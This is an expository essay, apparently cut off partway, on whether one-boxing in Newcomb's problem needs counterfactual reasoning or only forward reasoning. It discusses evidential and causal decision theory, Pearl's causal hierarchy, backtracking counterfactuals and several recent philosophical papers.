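# Newcomb's Problem: Does One-Boxing Require Counterfactual Reasoning or Only Forward Reasoning About a Decision Procedure?

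## What is Newcomb's problem, and what counts as counterfactual reasoning?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A reliable predictor forecasts whether someone will take one box or two. Before the person chooses, the predictor puts money in one of the boxes only if it forecast that the person would take that box alone. One-boxing means taking only that box, and two-boxing means taking both. Two principles of rational choice that seldom conflict lead to opposite choices here, and philosophers have argued since 1969 over which to give up.

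A separate dispute is about whether one-boxing requires counterfactual reasoning. Some people say it requires only forward reasoning: a person has a settled way of deciding, the predictor fills the box to match it, and the same way of deciding then produces the choice. Their opponents reply that this tacitly assumes the person committed in advance, and that a person already facing the boxes has to ask what would have happened had she chosen otherwise. How much the two sides really disagree depends on what "counterfactual" means, and people use the word in at least two ways.

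### The set-up and the payoffs

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, invented the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and later published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" in 1969. He then restated it for general readers in a letter that Martin Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974).

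In Nozick's version of the problem, a Being that has correctly predicted many people's choices, including the reader's, presents an agent with two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The Being puts the million in the second box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that she will take both or choose at random. She chooses after the Being has made its prediction and either filled the box or left it empty, and she knows all of this.

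Most later authors make the $1,000 box transparent. Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in the 1969 version, and that the change only makes the problem simpler to describe. The agent knows about the $1,000 either way.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
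| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People new to the problem tend to look for loopholes. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists conditions that close the usual ones and that he takes most writers to accept. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look directly into the future. After it fills the boxes, the agent has ample time to think and may change her mind. She cares only about the money from this one round, so she has no reason to build a reputation for later predictions.

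### Two calculations

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, meaning that if the agent one-boxes, there is a 99% chance that it forecast one-boxing, and if she two-boxes, there is a 99% chance that it forecast two-boxing. A good overall record does not guarantee either figure, a point Neal traces to an argument by the philosopher Isaac Levi. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 990 take both boxes. A predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everybody is right 99% of the time, but every one-boxer gets nothing. The standard problem excludes such predictors.

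Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. It weights each outcome by the probability of the relevant state of the world given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is an act, S ranges over the possible states, and u is the value of the outcome that A and S produce together. With money standing in for value, the two options come to:

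- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box, and by a wide margin.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several formulations. The one that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1981 is the easiest to apply here:

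U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. (Other versions use the probability that a state would obtain if the agent performed the act.) In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the opaque box is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. Let p be her probability that it is full. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the causal decision theorist does not need to know p. The difference is still $1,000 even if the predictor is certain to be right.

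The formulas differ only in that EDT uses P(S | A), the probability of the state given the act, where CDT uses P(K), a probability that stays the same across acts. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, described V, the result of EDT's formula, as a measure of an act's value as news, and U, the result of CDT's, as a measure of how effective the act is at bringing about what the agent wants.

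How good does the predictor have to be before the two theories part ways? Call its accuracy R. One-boxing then has an evidential value of $1,000,000 × R. Two-boxing has $1,000 × R + $1,001,000 × (1 − R), which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × R. One-boxing comes out ahead when

$2,000,000 × R > $1,001,000, that is, when R > 0.5005.

At any accuracy above 50.05%, therefore, EDT leads to taking one box and CDT to taking two. If the predictor is right 51% of the time, for example, the expected payoff under EDT is $510,000 for one box and $491,000 for two. The threshold equals one half plus half the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, so it is low because the sure prize is much smaller than the uncertain one. It would rise to 55% if the transparent box held $100,000. Many of the readers who wrote to Scientific American about the problem had calculated the .5005 figure themselves.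 In the letter that Gardner published, Nozick commented that they were assuming value rises in proportion to money, and that the cutoff changes if it does not.

This low threshold makes the puzzle less far-fetched, since the theories conflict even if the Being is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss rather than nearly infallible.

### Why neither calculation settles the matter

Schmidtz and Wright show why each side can look at the same payoffs and find its own answer obvious. When we sort the possible states by what the predictor forecast, as in the table above, two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both columns. Decision theorists say that it dominates. If we instead sort the states by whether the predictor was right, neither option is better in both cases. If the predictor was right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. If it was wrong, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing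 $1,001,000. The choice then depends on the chance of a correct forecast, which favors one-boxing.

In 1969 Nozick considered and rejected an obvious repair, which is to allow dominance reasoning only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. This would rule out the argument for two boxes, because the forecast is not independent of the choice. He rejected it because of cases like the following, which he repeats in the letter. A man knows that his father is either S, who carried a gene that kills in the mid-thirties and also inclines people toward scholarship, or T, who did not carry it. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing academia would be evidence that S is his father, so he signs up to play baseball. Nozick calls this "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father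 is but has no effect on who his father is.

Two-boxers see the same mistake in one-boxing. The parallel is persuasive, but Nozick was careful with it. He observed that whatever makes one case clear and the other puzzling might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who draws a parallel must explain why the puzzling case is less clear. He asked the same of the one-boxers who had written in to say that the problem is equivalent to one in which the human moves first and openly.

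According to Gardner's column, 89 of the first 148 letters favoured one box and 37 favoured two. The rest proposed some form of cheating or judged the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in the reference article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one. Neal, who defends two-boxing in realistic versions of the problem, concedes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

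### Three kinds of causal question

Both sides talk about what would happen if the agent chose one option or the other. A classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl can help us decide whether this is counterfactual reasoning. Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect by how much one must know to answer them. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, gives each kind of question its own notation.

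- **Association**, P(y | x): how likely is y, given that one sees x? Shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and sales records alone are enough to show it.
- **Intervention**, P(y | do(x)): how likely is y if one sets X to x? The do(·) marks that something from outside has replaced the mechanism that normally fixes X. Old sales records cannot show what happens if the shop doubles its price, because customers will react to the new price.
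- **Counterfactual**, P(Yₓ = y | X = x′, Y = y′): given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′, how likely is it that Y would have been y had X been x? An example is whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

The programming-language researcher James Koppel explains the same three levels with a dice game in *What is a Counterfactual*. A dealer rolls a die, and a player wins by guessing within 1 of the roll.

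Mary always bets on 6. She wins when the die shows 5 or 6, which is a third of the time. Someone who watched her for long enough could predict that rate by association, counting her wins without knowing the rules.

Now a friend persuades Mary to play 2 instead. She will win on a 1, 2 or 3, so her rate goes up to 1/2. Nobody has ever seen her play 2, so counting her past bets would not have given this figure. The friend can work it out from the rules of the game and the odds of the die, which is reasoning about an intervention.

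In one later round Mary plays 2 and loses, and a bystander remarks that she should have played 4. Her loss shows that the die came up 4, 5 or 6. A bet on 4 wins on a 3, 4 or 5, so it would have won in two of the three remaining cases, and the probability that she would have won is 2/3. The plain interventional question is how often a player wins when told to bet on 4, and the answer is 1/2. The two answers differ because the first uses Mary's actual loss as a clue to the roll.

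Koppel breaks the calculation into three steps. Abduction infers background facts from what happened (the die was 4, 5 or 6). Action changes something (Mary bets on 4). Prediction runs the altered round forward to see who wins. An interventional question needs only the last two steps.

The extra step also requires extra knowledge, as Koppel shows with an example. Suppose the dealer rolls with a different hand depending on which number the player picks. If Mary had picked 4, the dealer would have used the other hand and made a different roll. We learn nothing about that roll from her actual loss, so the probability that she would have won with a 4 returns to 1/2.

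| Question | Dealer always uses the same hand | Dealer switches hands with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| How often does Mary win when she bets on 6? | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| How often would she win if told to play 2? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How often would she win if told to play 4? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| She played 2 and lost. Would she have won with 4? | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Only the last row differs. An investigator could send a thousand Marys to a thousand tables, give them every possible instruction and record every result, and the two kinds of dealer would produce the same statistics. Answering the bystander requires knowing how the game uses its randomness, and in particular whether the roll would have stayed the same if the bet had changed. Medicine has the same difficulty, because a trial can measure how often a drug works, but nobody can rerun it on the same patients to see how they would have fared without the drug.

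In *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*, Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021) make the structure explicit with a programming language. They observe that ordinary conditioning cannot express a counterfactual, because conditioning on both "she played 2" and "she played 4" is a contradiction. Their language in effect runs the program twice with the same random background, once as things happened and once with the change made. Evidence from the actual run then narrows down the background for the altered one. In their example, a variant of the dice game with the numbers 0 to 6, a player who chose 1 and lost must have faced a 3, 4, 5 or 6, so a choice of 4 would have won with probability 3/4. Without the evidence of the loss, a choice of 4 wins with probability 3/7.

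### The narrow and the broad sense of "counterfactual"

In the narrow sense, a counterfactual is a question like the bystander's. To answer it, one starts from something that actually happened, infers background facts from it, changes something earlier, and recomputes the outcome. Pearl's followers use the word this way. For example, *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes counterfactual reasoning as relating the actual world to hypothetical variants of it. In forward reasoning, one sets a variable and follows its consequences in causal order, without inferring background facts from an observed outcome.

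By this standard, neither of the two textbook calculations is counterfactual, because the agent has not opened the opaque box and so has no outcome to reason back from. The EDT calculation is associational. It does run backward in a way, since the act is evidence about whatever earlier state of the agent the predictor detected, but the agent does not then suppose that anything is changed. The CDT calculation is interventional, since the agent supposes the act is set, holds the forecast and the contents fixed, and adds up the money.

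Narrow counterfactuals arise naturally once the boxes are open. A two-boxer who finds only $1,000 can infer that the opaque box was empty and conclude that she would have had nothing if she had taken only that box. A one-boxer who finds the million can conclude that she would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that the contents would have been the same if the choice had been different, much as the answer of 2/3 depended on the dealer using the same hand.

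Philosophers mostly use the word more broadly, for any supposition about what would happen if something were so, including options that the agent has not yet taken or ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that, despite the name, the supposition need not be false. A doctor may say that if Jones had taken arsenic he would show exactly the symptoms he is showing, and mean it as evidence that Jones did take arsenic. An agent who thinks "if I were to take one box, I would get such-and-such" is reasoning counterfactually in this sense, even if she goes on to take one box. Some authors would therefore rename causal decision theory "counterfactual decision theory".

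The two usages are easy to confuse because any interventional question can be rephrased as a counterfactual one. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the example of "what will happen if we double the price?", which can be rephrased as "what would happen had the price been twice its current value?" But interventional information alone is not enough to answer a question that involves real retrospection. The grammar of a question therefore doesn't reliably show which kind it is.

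Much of the argument about one-boxing goes wrong because people use "counterfactual reasoning" in different senses. Koppel wrote his explanation for a prize that Chris Leong, a writer on decision theory, had offered for work on counterfactuals. In the discussion under the announcement, *$1000 USD prize circular dependency of counterfactuals*, one commenter assumed that nearly everyone who thinks about Newcomb's problem reasons counterfactually. Koppel sees only forward reasoning in it. Both can be right if the commenter means the broad sense and Koppel the narrow one.

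The question about one-boxing has two versions. The narrow version asks whether, to arrive at one-boxing, an agent needs to start from something that has already happened, reason back to the facts behind it, and then work out how things would have gone had she chosen differently. She has not seen what is in the opaque box, but she knows that the predictor has finished its work, and people disagree about whether that knowledge gives her something to reason back from. The broad version asks whether she needs to suppose anything at all about a choice she may not make. The answer is almost trivially yes, since comparing two options means thinking about at least one that she will not take. It is harder to say whether, when she considers the other option, she should suppose that only the movement of her hand toward the boxes is different, or also the way of deciding that the predictor examined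 before it filled them.

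## What do counterfactuals say about the boxes, and must they keep the past fixed?

Two-boxers also rely openly on counterfactuals. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. This is counterfactual reasoning in the broad sense, and it does not by itself favour two-boxing. An agent could conclude that if she took only the opaque box, the predictor would have foreseen it and put the million in. Gibbard and Harper arrive at two-boxing because they rule that answer out, and the dispute is over whether they should.

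### The derivation of two-boxing

Write A □→ S for "if I did A, S would result". Gibbard and Harper, refining a proposal by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, define the expected utility of an act as

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(S)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes S. EDT's formula has P(S | A) in the place of P(A □→ S). Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, reconstructs their route from this definition to two boxes. With M for "the million is in the opaque box" and money standing in for value, it goes as follows.

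1. One-boxing yields the million if M would be true and nothing otherwise, so U(one) = P(one □→ M) × $1,000,000.
2. Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 or $1,000, so U(two) = P(two □→ M) × $1,001,000 + P(two □→ not M) × $1,000.
3. Gibbard and Harper call a state causally independent of the choice between two acts when it would obtain given one act if and only if it would obtain given the other. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so they take M to be independent in this sense.
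4. The agent must therefore give "one □→ M" and "two □→ M" the same probability, p.
5. One-boxing then comes to $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000.

The result holds even if value does not rise in proportion to money. Dorst assigns the four payoffs values of 0, 10, 100 and 101, and two-boxing still leads by 10 − 9p, which is never less than 1.

The argument depends on step 3. Suppose an agent facing a 99% accurate predictor thinks it 99% likely that the million would be there if she took one box, and 1% likely that it would be there if she took both. The same formula then gives her $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same figures as EDT. Whether Gibbard and Harper's definition leads to one box or two depends on how she interprets the counterfactuals in it.

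Lewis's 1981 version builds the same reading into its dependency hypotheses, each of which amounts to a pair of counterfactuals. One hypothesis, for example, is that the box is full whatever the agent does, so she would get $1,000,000 if she took one box and $1,001,000 if she took both. She weights each hypothesis by her unconditional credence in it, so the evidence her act would give about the forecast does not affect the calculation. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* proves that Lewis's formula agrees with Gibbard and Harper's as long as there is always a definite fact about what each act would lead to.

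Lewis doubted that there is always such a fact, and Gallow shows why this matters. Consider a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. Each then gets probability zero, so this terrible bet has an expected utility of zero, the same as declining it. Lewis avoids the problem by letting a hypothesis specify only the chances that each act would give to each outcome.

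Some philosophers now distinguish the counterfactual theory from the causal one, and Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) argues that the counterfactual theory is better. In one of his cases, you want a window broken and somebody else's rock is already flying toward it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the breaking, but the window would break without it, so throwing only wastes effort. Gallow replies that the founders of causal decision theory cared about what an agent can influence, and that whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. Hedden and Gallow agree that you shouldn't throw the rock, and they disagree mostly about what Lewis and his contemporaries meant by "causal".

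### Why Lewis keeps the past fixed

Philosophers usually assess a counterfactual by considering possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. "If A, then S" is true if S holds in the world most similar to ours where A is true. Its truth therefore depends on what counts as similar. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, illustrates this with an example from Frank Jackson. Fred teeters on the edge of a tall roof and then steps down. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another says that he would have lived, because he is not suicidal and would have jumped only with a net below him.

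Neither onlooker seems to be wrong. The pessimist keeps the scene as it was and adds a jump. The optimist reasons back from the jump to whatever would have led to it, so her counterfactual is a backtracking one. Lewis argued that only the pessimist's kind describes what an act would cause, and he understandably wanted a theory of choice to use that kind. There is no net under Fred, so if he jumped because "if I jumped, there would be a net", he would die. Two-boxers think that a one-boxer who counts on the million makes a similar mistake.

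If determinism is true, the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, settles its state at every other time. The pessimist's reading then can't rely on a world where the agent acts differently but our laws hold and every particular fact before the act is the same. In Lewis's account, the most similar world matches ours until shortly before the act, when a "miracle", a small local violation of our laws, lets the agent act differently. The miracle happens long after the predictor has finished with the boxes, so if the opaque box is in fact empty, it is also empty in the most similar world where the agent one-boxes.

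We seem to hold fixed whatever the act does not influence, whether it comes earlier or later, so "keep the past fixed" is not quite the right summary. McNamara borrows a case that the literature credits to Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline a bet on a coin that is already spinning, and it lands heads. Most people accept that you would have won if you had taken the bet, although the coin landed after your decision. They do not accept that you would have won if someone had tossed a different coin. Similarly, the answer about Mary's lost bet depended on whether the dealer would have rolled with the same hand. Gallow notes that some causal decision theorists use interventions to stipulate that whatever the act does not influence stays fixed.

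### The backtracking reading

Imagine that the predictor is always right and that the agent has taken both boxes and left with $1,000. Gallow offers two remarks about her:

- If she had one-boxed, the predictor would have forecast it, and she would have had $1,000,000.
- If she had one-boxed, the predictor would still have forecast two-boxing, and she would have had nothing.

Many people can hear both as true. Gallow compares his two readings with Terence Horgan's *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981). Horgan defended one-boxing on the grounds that the backtracking reading is legitimate and that an agent who deliberates with it should take one box.

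*Two-boxing is irrational* considers two statements that an agent might make before choosing: "If I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted that I would" and "If I were to two-box, the predictor would have predicted that I would". On the non-backtracking reading, the forecast stays the same whatever she does, so, oddly, one of these statements is false even when the predictor is always right. The article casts doubt on this reading as an account of English, since people often give backward-looking conditionals a backtracking reading.

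Dorst tries to derive one-boxing from Gibbard and Harper's own formula. He argues that for an agent to be so confident that the forecast matches her choice, the predictor must be right in nearly all the nearby possible worlds where she faces the boxes. If it is right in all of them, then in the nearest one-boxing world the forecast is one-boxing and the box is full, and in the nearest two-boxing world the forecast is two-boxing and the box is empty. M is then no longer independent of the choice in the sense of step 3. On his scale of values, one-boxing scores 100 and two-boxing scores 10.

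Dorst assumes that the predictor is right in every nearby world, but a follower of Lewis can reject this. If the predictor has forecast two-boxing, then Lewis's most similar one-boxing world has the same forecast and a small miracle, so the predictor is wrong there. Such worlds may be very rare among those the agent considers likely, but a counterfactual is about the most similar world, not the typical one. Dorst's assumption therefore already sets Lewis's ordering aside. His argument does show that, by the causal theorists' own formula, an agent should take one box if she thinks the predictor would still have been right had she chosen differently.

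He also argues that counterfactual dependence on the past can be harmless. If he goes to the zoo today, then a year ago he was one year away from going, and if he stays at home, he was not. Yet nobody would say that today's outing causes anything last year. The example shows that a fact can depend on an act without being an effect of it. It helps less with the boxes, because the fact about the zoo concerns last year only in its wording, whereas the banknotes are either physically in the box or not.

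Most writers have assumed that the whole problem depends on whether backtracking is acceptable. John Martin Fischer disagreed, arguing that a two-boxer can grant that the forecast would have been different if she had chosen differently and still argue from dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replies that this argument fails. Carlson is right about the arithmetic, because the dominance argument compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and nothing with $1,000, while an agent who grants the backtracking counterfactuals thinks that her options are $1,000,000 and $1,000.

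Horgan later came to think that the dispute ends in a stalemate. English permits both readings, so each side has to explain why its own should guide choice. A one-boxer can say that if she deliberates with the backtracking reading, she will almost certainly be rich. A two-boxer can answer that, whatever is in the box, she would be $1,000 richer if she deliberated with the other reading. But the one-boxer is assuming that the forecast varies with how she deliberates, while the two-boxer is holding it fixed, so each already uses the reading they are defending.

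### Leong's constructed worlds

Chris Leong tries to get past this by asking what a counterfactual is. In *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, he gives the example of a student with a test on Friday who can either study or go to the beach. The student believes in determinism and reasons that studying is pointless because the result has been settled since the start of time.

Leong argues that the student has confused two ways of looking at the world. In what he calls raw reality, only one thing ever happens. The result is settled, but partly because whether the student studies is settled too, so there is no choice to think about. The student has a choice only in what Leong calls augmented reality, which adds imagined possibilities to the actual one. One of the options is actual, although the student does not yet know which, and the rest are imagined. So even if the student in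 fact passes, the imagined student on the beach can still fail.

Leong then applies the same thought to the past. If we construct an alternative world by changing only the choice and running events forward from there, we get an agent who was, in every respect, going to go left until she magically went right. Leong considers this inconsistent, and he doubts that a world in which our physics fails "could have happened". The natural repair is to change the earlier facts so that they lead to the new choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who was always going to choose differently would have looked different to the predictor, which would have filled the box accordingly.

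Leong denies that this makes the choice a cause of the forecast, because the backward step is part of the procedure for building the world, not an event within it. A novelist may decide on the ending first and then write a childhood that leads up to it, but in the novel the childhood still comes first and shapes what follows. Likewise, in the constructed world the agent's character leads to the forecast, the forecast leads to the contents of the box, and causes always precede their effects. If someone wants to call any difference in the past "backward causation", Leong will accept the term and ask why backward causation in that sense is objectionable. He would also replace the strange-sounding claim "if I chose differently, the past would be different" with the claim that a version of me who would choose differently belongs to a world with a different past.

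A commenter under the post asked why the augmented view is needed when one could calculate which payoffs each kind of agent gets. Leong replied that comparing several kinds of agent already involves counterfactuals, because only one of them is actual. This is again the broad sense of "counterfactual". His construction works back from a supposed choice to the conditions that would have produced it, so it is not forward reasoning. It is also not counterfactual in the narrow sense, because it does not start from an observed result.

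Leong admits that he has no complete theory of counterfactuals, and his appeal to consistency proves less than he needs. Lewis's miracle worlds break our laws but contain no contradiction, and Lewis knew that either the laws or the past had to differ. If we keep the laws, as Leong does, some of the past must change, but perhaps not the part that matters. McNamara describes an account by Cian Dorr in which the most similar world obeys our laws perfectly and has the same visible history, differing only in microscopic details that eventually lead to a different choice. In such a world the predictor could have made the same measurements, written down the same forecast and left the same box empty. Consistency requires a different forecast only if the predictor's method never fails in any world that obeys our laws. Leong does assume a perfect predictor, and his argument depends on that assumption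 more than he suggests when he appeals to consistency.

### Independent and contingent free choice

The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny makes the assumption explicit in *Contingent free choice* (2019). The paper is mainly about quantum physics, but he uses Newcomb's problem to distinguish two meanings of "she could have chosen otherwise".

Under independent free choice, everything that her choice could not have affected would have been the same whichever option she took. If Q is any statement about such matters, then for every option A, Q is true exactly when A □→ Q is true. Under contingent free choice, there need only be, for each option, some possible world in which she takes it. The rest of that world, including its past, may differ from ours. This leaves room for a further assumption, that the forecast is correct in every possible world:

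A □→ (the predictor forecast A), for every option A.

| | Independent free choice | Contingent free choice, with a forecast correct in every world |
|---|---|---|
| Could she have chosen otherwise? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the actual forecast correct? | Yes | Yes |
| What if she had chosen otherwise? | Same forecast, now wrong | Different forecast, still right |
| Better choice | Two boxes | One box |

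Fourny concludes that both choices are equally rational and follow from different assumptions. The table shows where one-boxers and two-boxers disagree, but not which assumption an agent should make. Contingent free choice leads to one-boxing only when combined with the extra assumption about the forecast, and Fourny says that assumption is optional.

His account of the two-boxer is also too strong. He makes it a condition of independent free choice that the choice is statistically uncorrelated with everything it could not affect, and he argues that this goes together with counterfactual independence. Newcomb's problem has counterfactual independence without statistical independence. Causal decision theorists accept that the forecast and the choice are highly correlated, and deny only that the forecast would have been different if the choice had been different.

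Fourny uses entangled particles to make dependence without causation look less strange. Two distant physicists, Peter and Mary, measure their particles along the same axis and always get matching results. Had Peter's result been different, Mary's would have been too, although no signal passes between them. The analogy is imperfect because Peter chooses the axis but not the result. The example therefore links two outcomes, while the one-boxer needs a link between a choice and something that the choice does not affect.

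### What a fixed past costs under determinism

The philosopher Arif Ahmed uses determinism to argue against causal decision theory. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world yesterday was one that would cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

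Suzie believes that she is free to take either bet and that past causes determine which one she takes. P is about yesterday, so a causal decision theorist holds it fixed. Bet 1 is then better by $9 whether P is true or false, and she should take it. But Suzie can work out in advance how each bet would turn out. If she takes Bet 1, yesterday's world did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

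The reasoning that leads Suzie to Bet 1 is the two-boxer's reasoning. McNamara reports that Adam Elga thinks anyone sympathetic to the spirit of causal decision theory is under pressure to accept Bet 1's equivalent in a closely related case. McNamara finds that choice absurd. The discomfort is greater than in Newcomb's problem because a two-boxer can at least hope that the predictor made a mistake, while Suzie has no such hope, given what she believes.

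Lewis's small miracles cause a different problem. Let L be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are the laws of nature, and suppose that an agent is almost certain of L. She may take a bet that pays $1 if L is true or a bet that pays $1 if L is false. Surely she should bet on L. Suppose that L is true and she does. On Lewis's account, if she had bet against L instead, a miracle would have occurred, L would have been false, and she would have won that bet as well. By this calculation, she may therefore bet against L even though she is almost certain of it, and she must do so if she gives any credence to L's being false whatever she does. Holding both the past and the laws fixed does not solve the problem, because together they leave only one thing she can do.

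Several recent papers try to defend the causal theory against these cases by being more selective about what stays fixed. Sandgren and Williamson, in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, distinguish counterfactuals that are relevant to deliberation from those that are not. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, addresses the conflict between determinism and our ordinary causal judgements, and holds that neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, answers Elga partly by treating the laws as predictors and partly by considering how an agent's assessment of her options changes with her confidence about what she will do.

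McNamara's proposal is the easiest to apply to the boxes. He thinks we hold fixed the answers to questions that the context makes salient, provided those answers are causally independent of the options and compatible with each of them. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, and holding the answer fixed leads to taking both boxes. In his version of the bet on the past, two questions are salient, one about the past and one about the laws, and an agent cannot hold both answers fixed. He lets neither answer constrain the counterfactuals, so the calculation gives the same result as EDT, and the agent takes the bet she expects to win.

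One might ask why the salient question in Newcomb's problem shouldn't be whether the predictor is accurate, since holding that answer fixed would favour taking one box. McNamara replies that only a backtracking counterfactual could hold it fixed, which will not persuade anyone who thinks backtracking is the right way to deliberate. His other reply is stronger. Once the forecast exists, the agent's choice makes it right or wrong, so she plausibly influences its accuracy, whereas she does not influence the amount of money in the box.

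Boris Kment goes further in *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), arguing that whether an agent should reason as EDT or as CDT prescribes depends partly on whether she believes that facts beyond her influence determine her action. His theory agrees with orthodox CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem but not others. Most of these proposals still support two-boxing, but the simple principle often given for it, that one should hold fixed everything one cannot influence, is no longer a general rule.

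### How far back may an agent reason?

Backtracking can also support bad decisions. Nozick's would-be scholar signed up for baseball because choosing academia would have been evidence that he had inherited a fatal gene. He could defend his choice by saying, "If I became a scholar, my father would have been the carrier." In the smoking lesion case, where a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer, people who reasoned this way would give up smoking even though it does them no harm. A one-boxer who defends backtracking needs a reason to accept such counterfactuals about the predictor but not about the father.

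The philosophers whom Gallow calls backtrackers let the past vary only in microscopic ways and hold its visible features fixed. This rules out changing the man's father and, ordinarily, the contents of the box, since a million dollars in banknotes is a visible feature of the past. This kind of backtracking still supports taking both boxes, unless the predictor is so good that no possible world that obeys the laws of nature combines the other choice with the same prediction.

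Leong's appeal to consistency suggests a different limit, which is to change the past only as far as the new choice requires. This works well for the father, because the gene merely inclines people toward scholarship, so a lawful world could contain the same father and a son who weighed the two careers differently. With a perfect predictor, every lawful world in which the agent one-boxes has a full box, so consistency requires a changed forecast. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, some lawful worlds contain a mistake, and consistency no longer requires the forecast to change. This would be a serious restriction, since most discussions of Newcomb's problem allow for a fallible predictor.

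The argument extends to a predictor that makes mistakes if we specify where the mistakes come from. Suppose the predictor reads everything about the agent that settles her choice, and gets the forecast wrong exactly when a ten-sided die shows a ten. The die has nothing to do with how she decides, so we can hold it fixed while we suppose a different choice. The forecast must then change along with the choice whatever the die shows, because a ten makes it wrong for either choice and any other number makes it right for either. One-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

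The same treatment does not bring back the worry about the father. The gene is an unreliable guide to the son's career because of the son's own tastes and reasons, which we would expect to be different if he chose differently. His father can stay as he was. The contrast holds only if the predictor's errors come from outside the agent. If the predictor relies on something that merely inclines the agent toward one option, as the gene does, we can suppose that she chooses differently and keep the forecast fixed.

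## How can one-boxing be reached by forward reasoning alone?

In the argument with the ten-sided die, the agent supposes that she chooses differently, reasons back to what the predictor would have predicted, and then works forward to the money. James Koppel thinks she can skip the backward step by starting earlier. In January 2022, posting as Darmani, he told Chris Leong that he did not understand what counterfactuals had to do with Newcomb's problem. In his account, you decide what kind of chooser you are, the predictor fills the boxes to match, and you choose as that kind of chooser would. "It's all forward reasoning," he wrote, adding that it seems a bit weird only because the decision happens long before you face the boxes.

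Koppel meant "counterfactual" in the narrow sense. We can check his claim by writing the problem as a short computer program, the form he uses for causal questions.

### Causal models as programs

Pearl's three kinds of question all concern structural causal models. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by four parts: background variables, whose values are set outside the model; the variables that the model explains; a function for each explained variable that gives its value in terms of some of the others; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Koppel and Jackson (2020), in *Demystifying Dependence*, describe the same object as a deterministic program with random inputs. Each line assigns a value to one variable using only the inputs and the lines above it, so anyone who knew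 the inputs could work out the value of every other variable.

Koppel gave Leong an example about wet grass, which in plain words goes like this:

```
coin      = heads or tails, with equal probability
rain      = true if coin is heads
sprinkler = true if there is no rain
wet grass = true if there is rain or the sprinkler is on
```

An intervention replaces one of these assignments with a constant and leaves the rest unchanged. If a gardener disables the sprinkler, the third line becomes "sprinkler = false". The grass is then wet only if it rains, which has probability 1/2. A neighbour who merely sees that the sprinkler is off can infer that it is raining, so she can be certain that the grass is wet.

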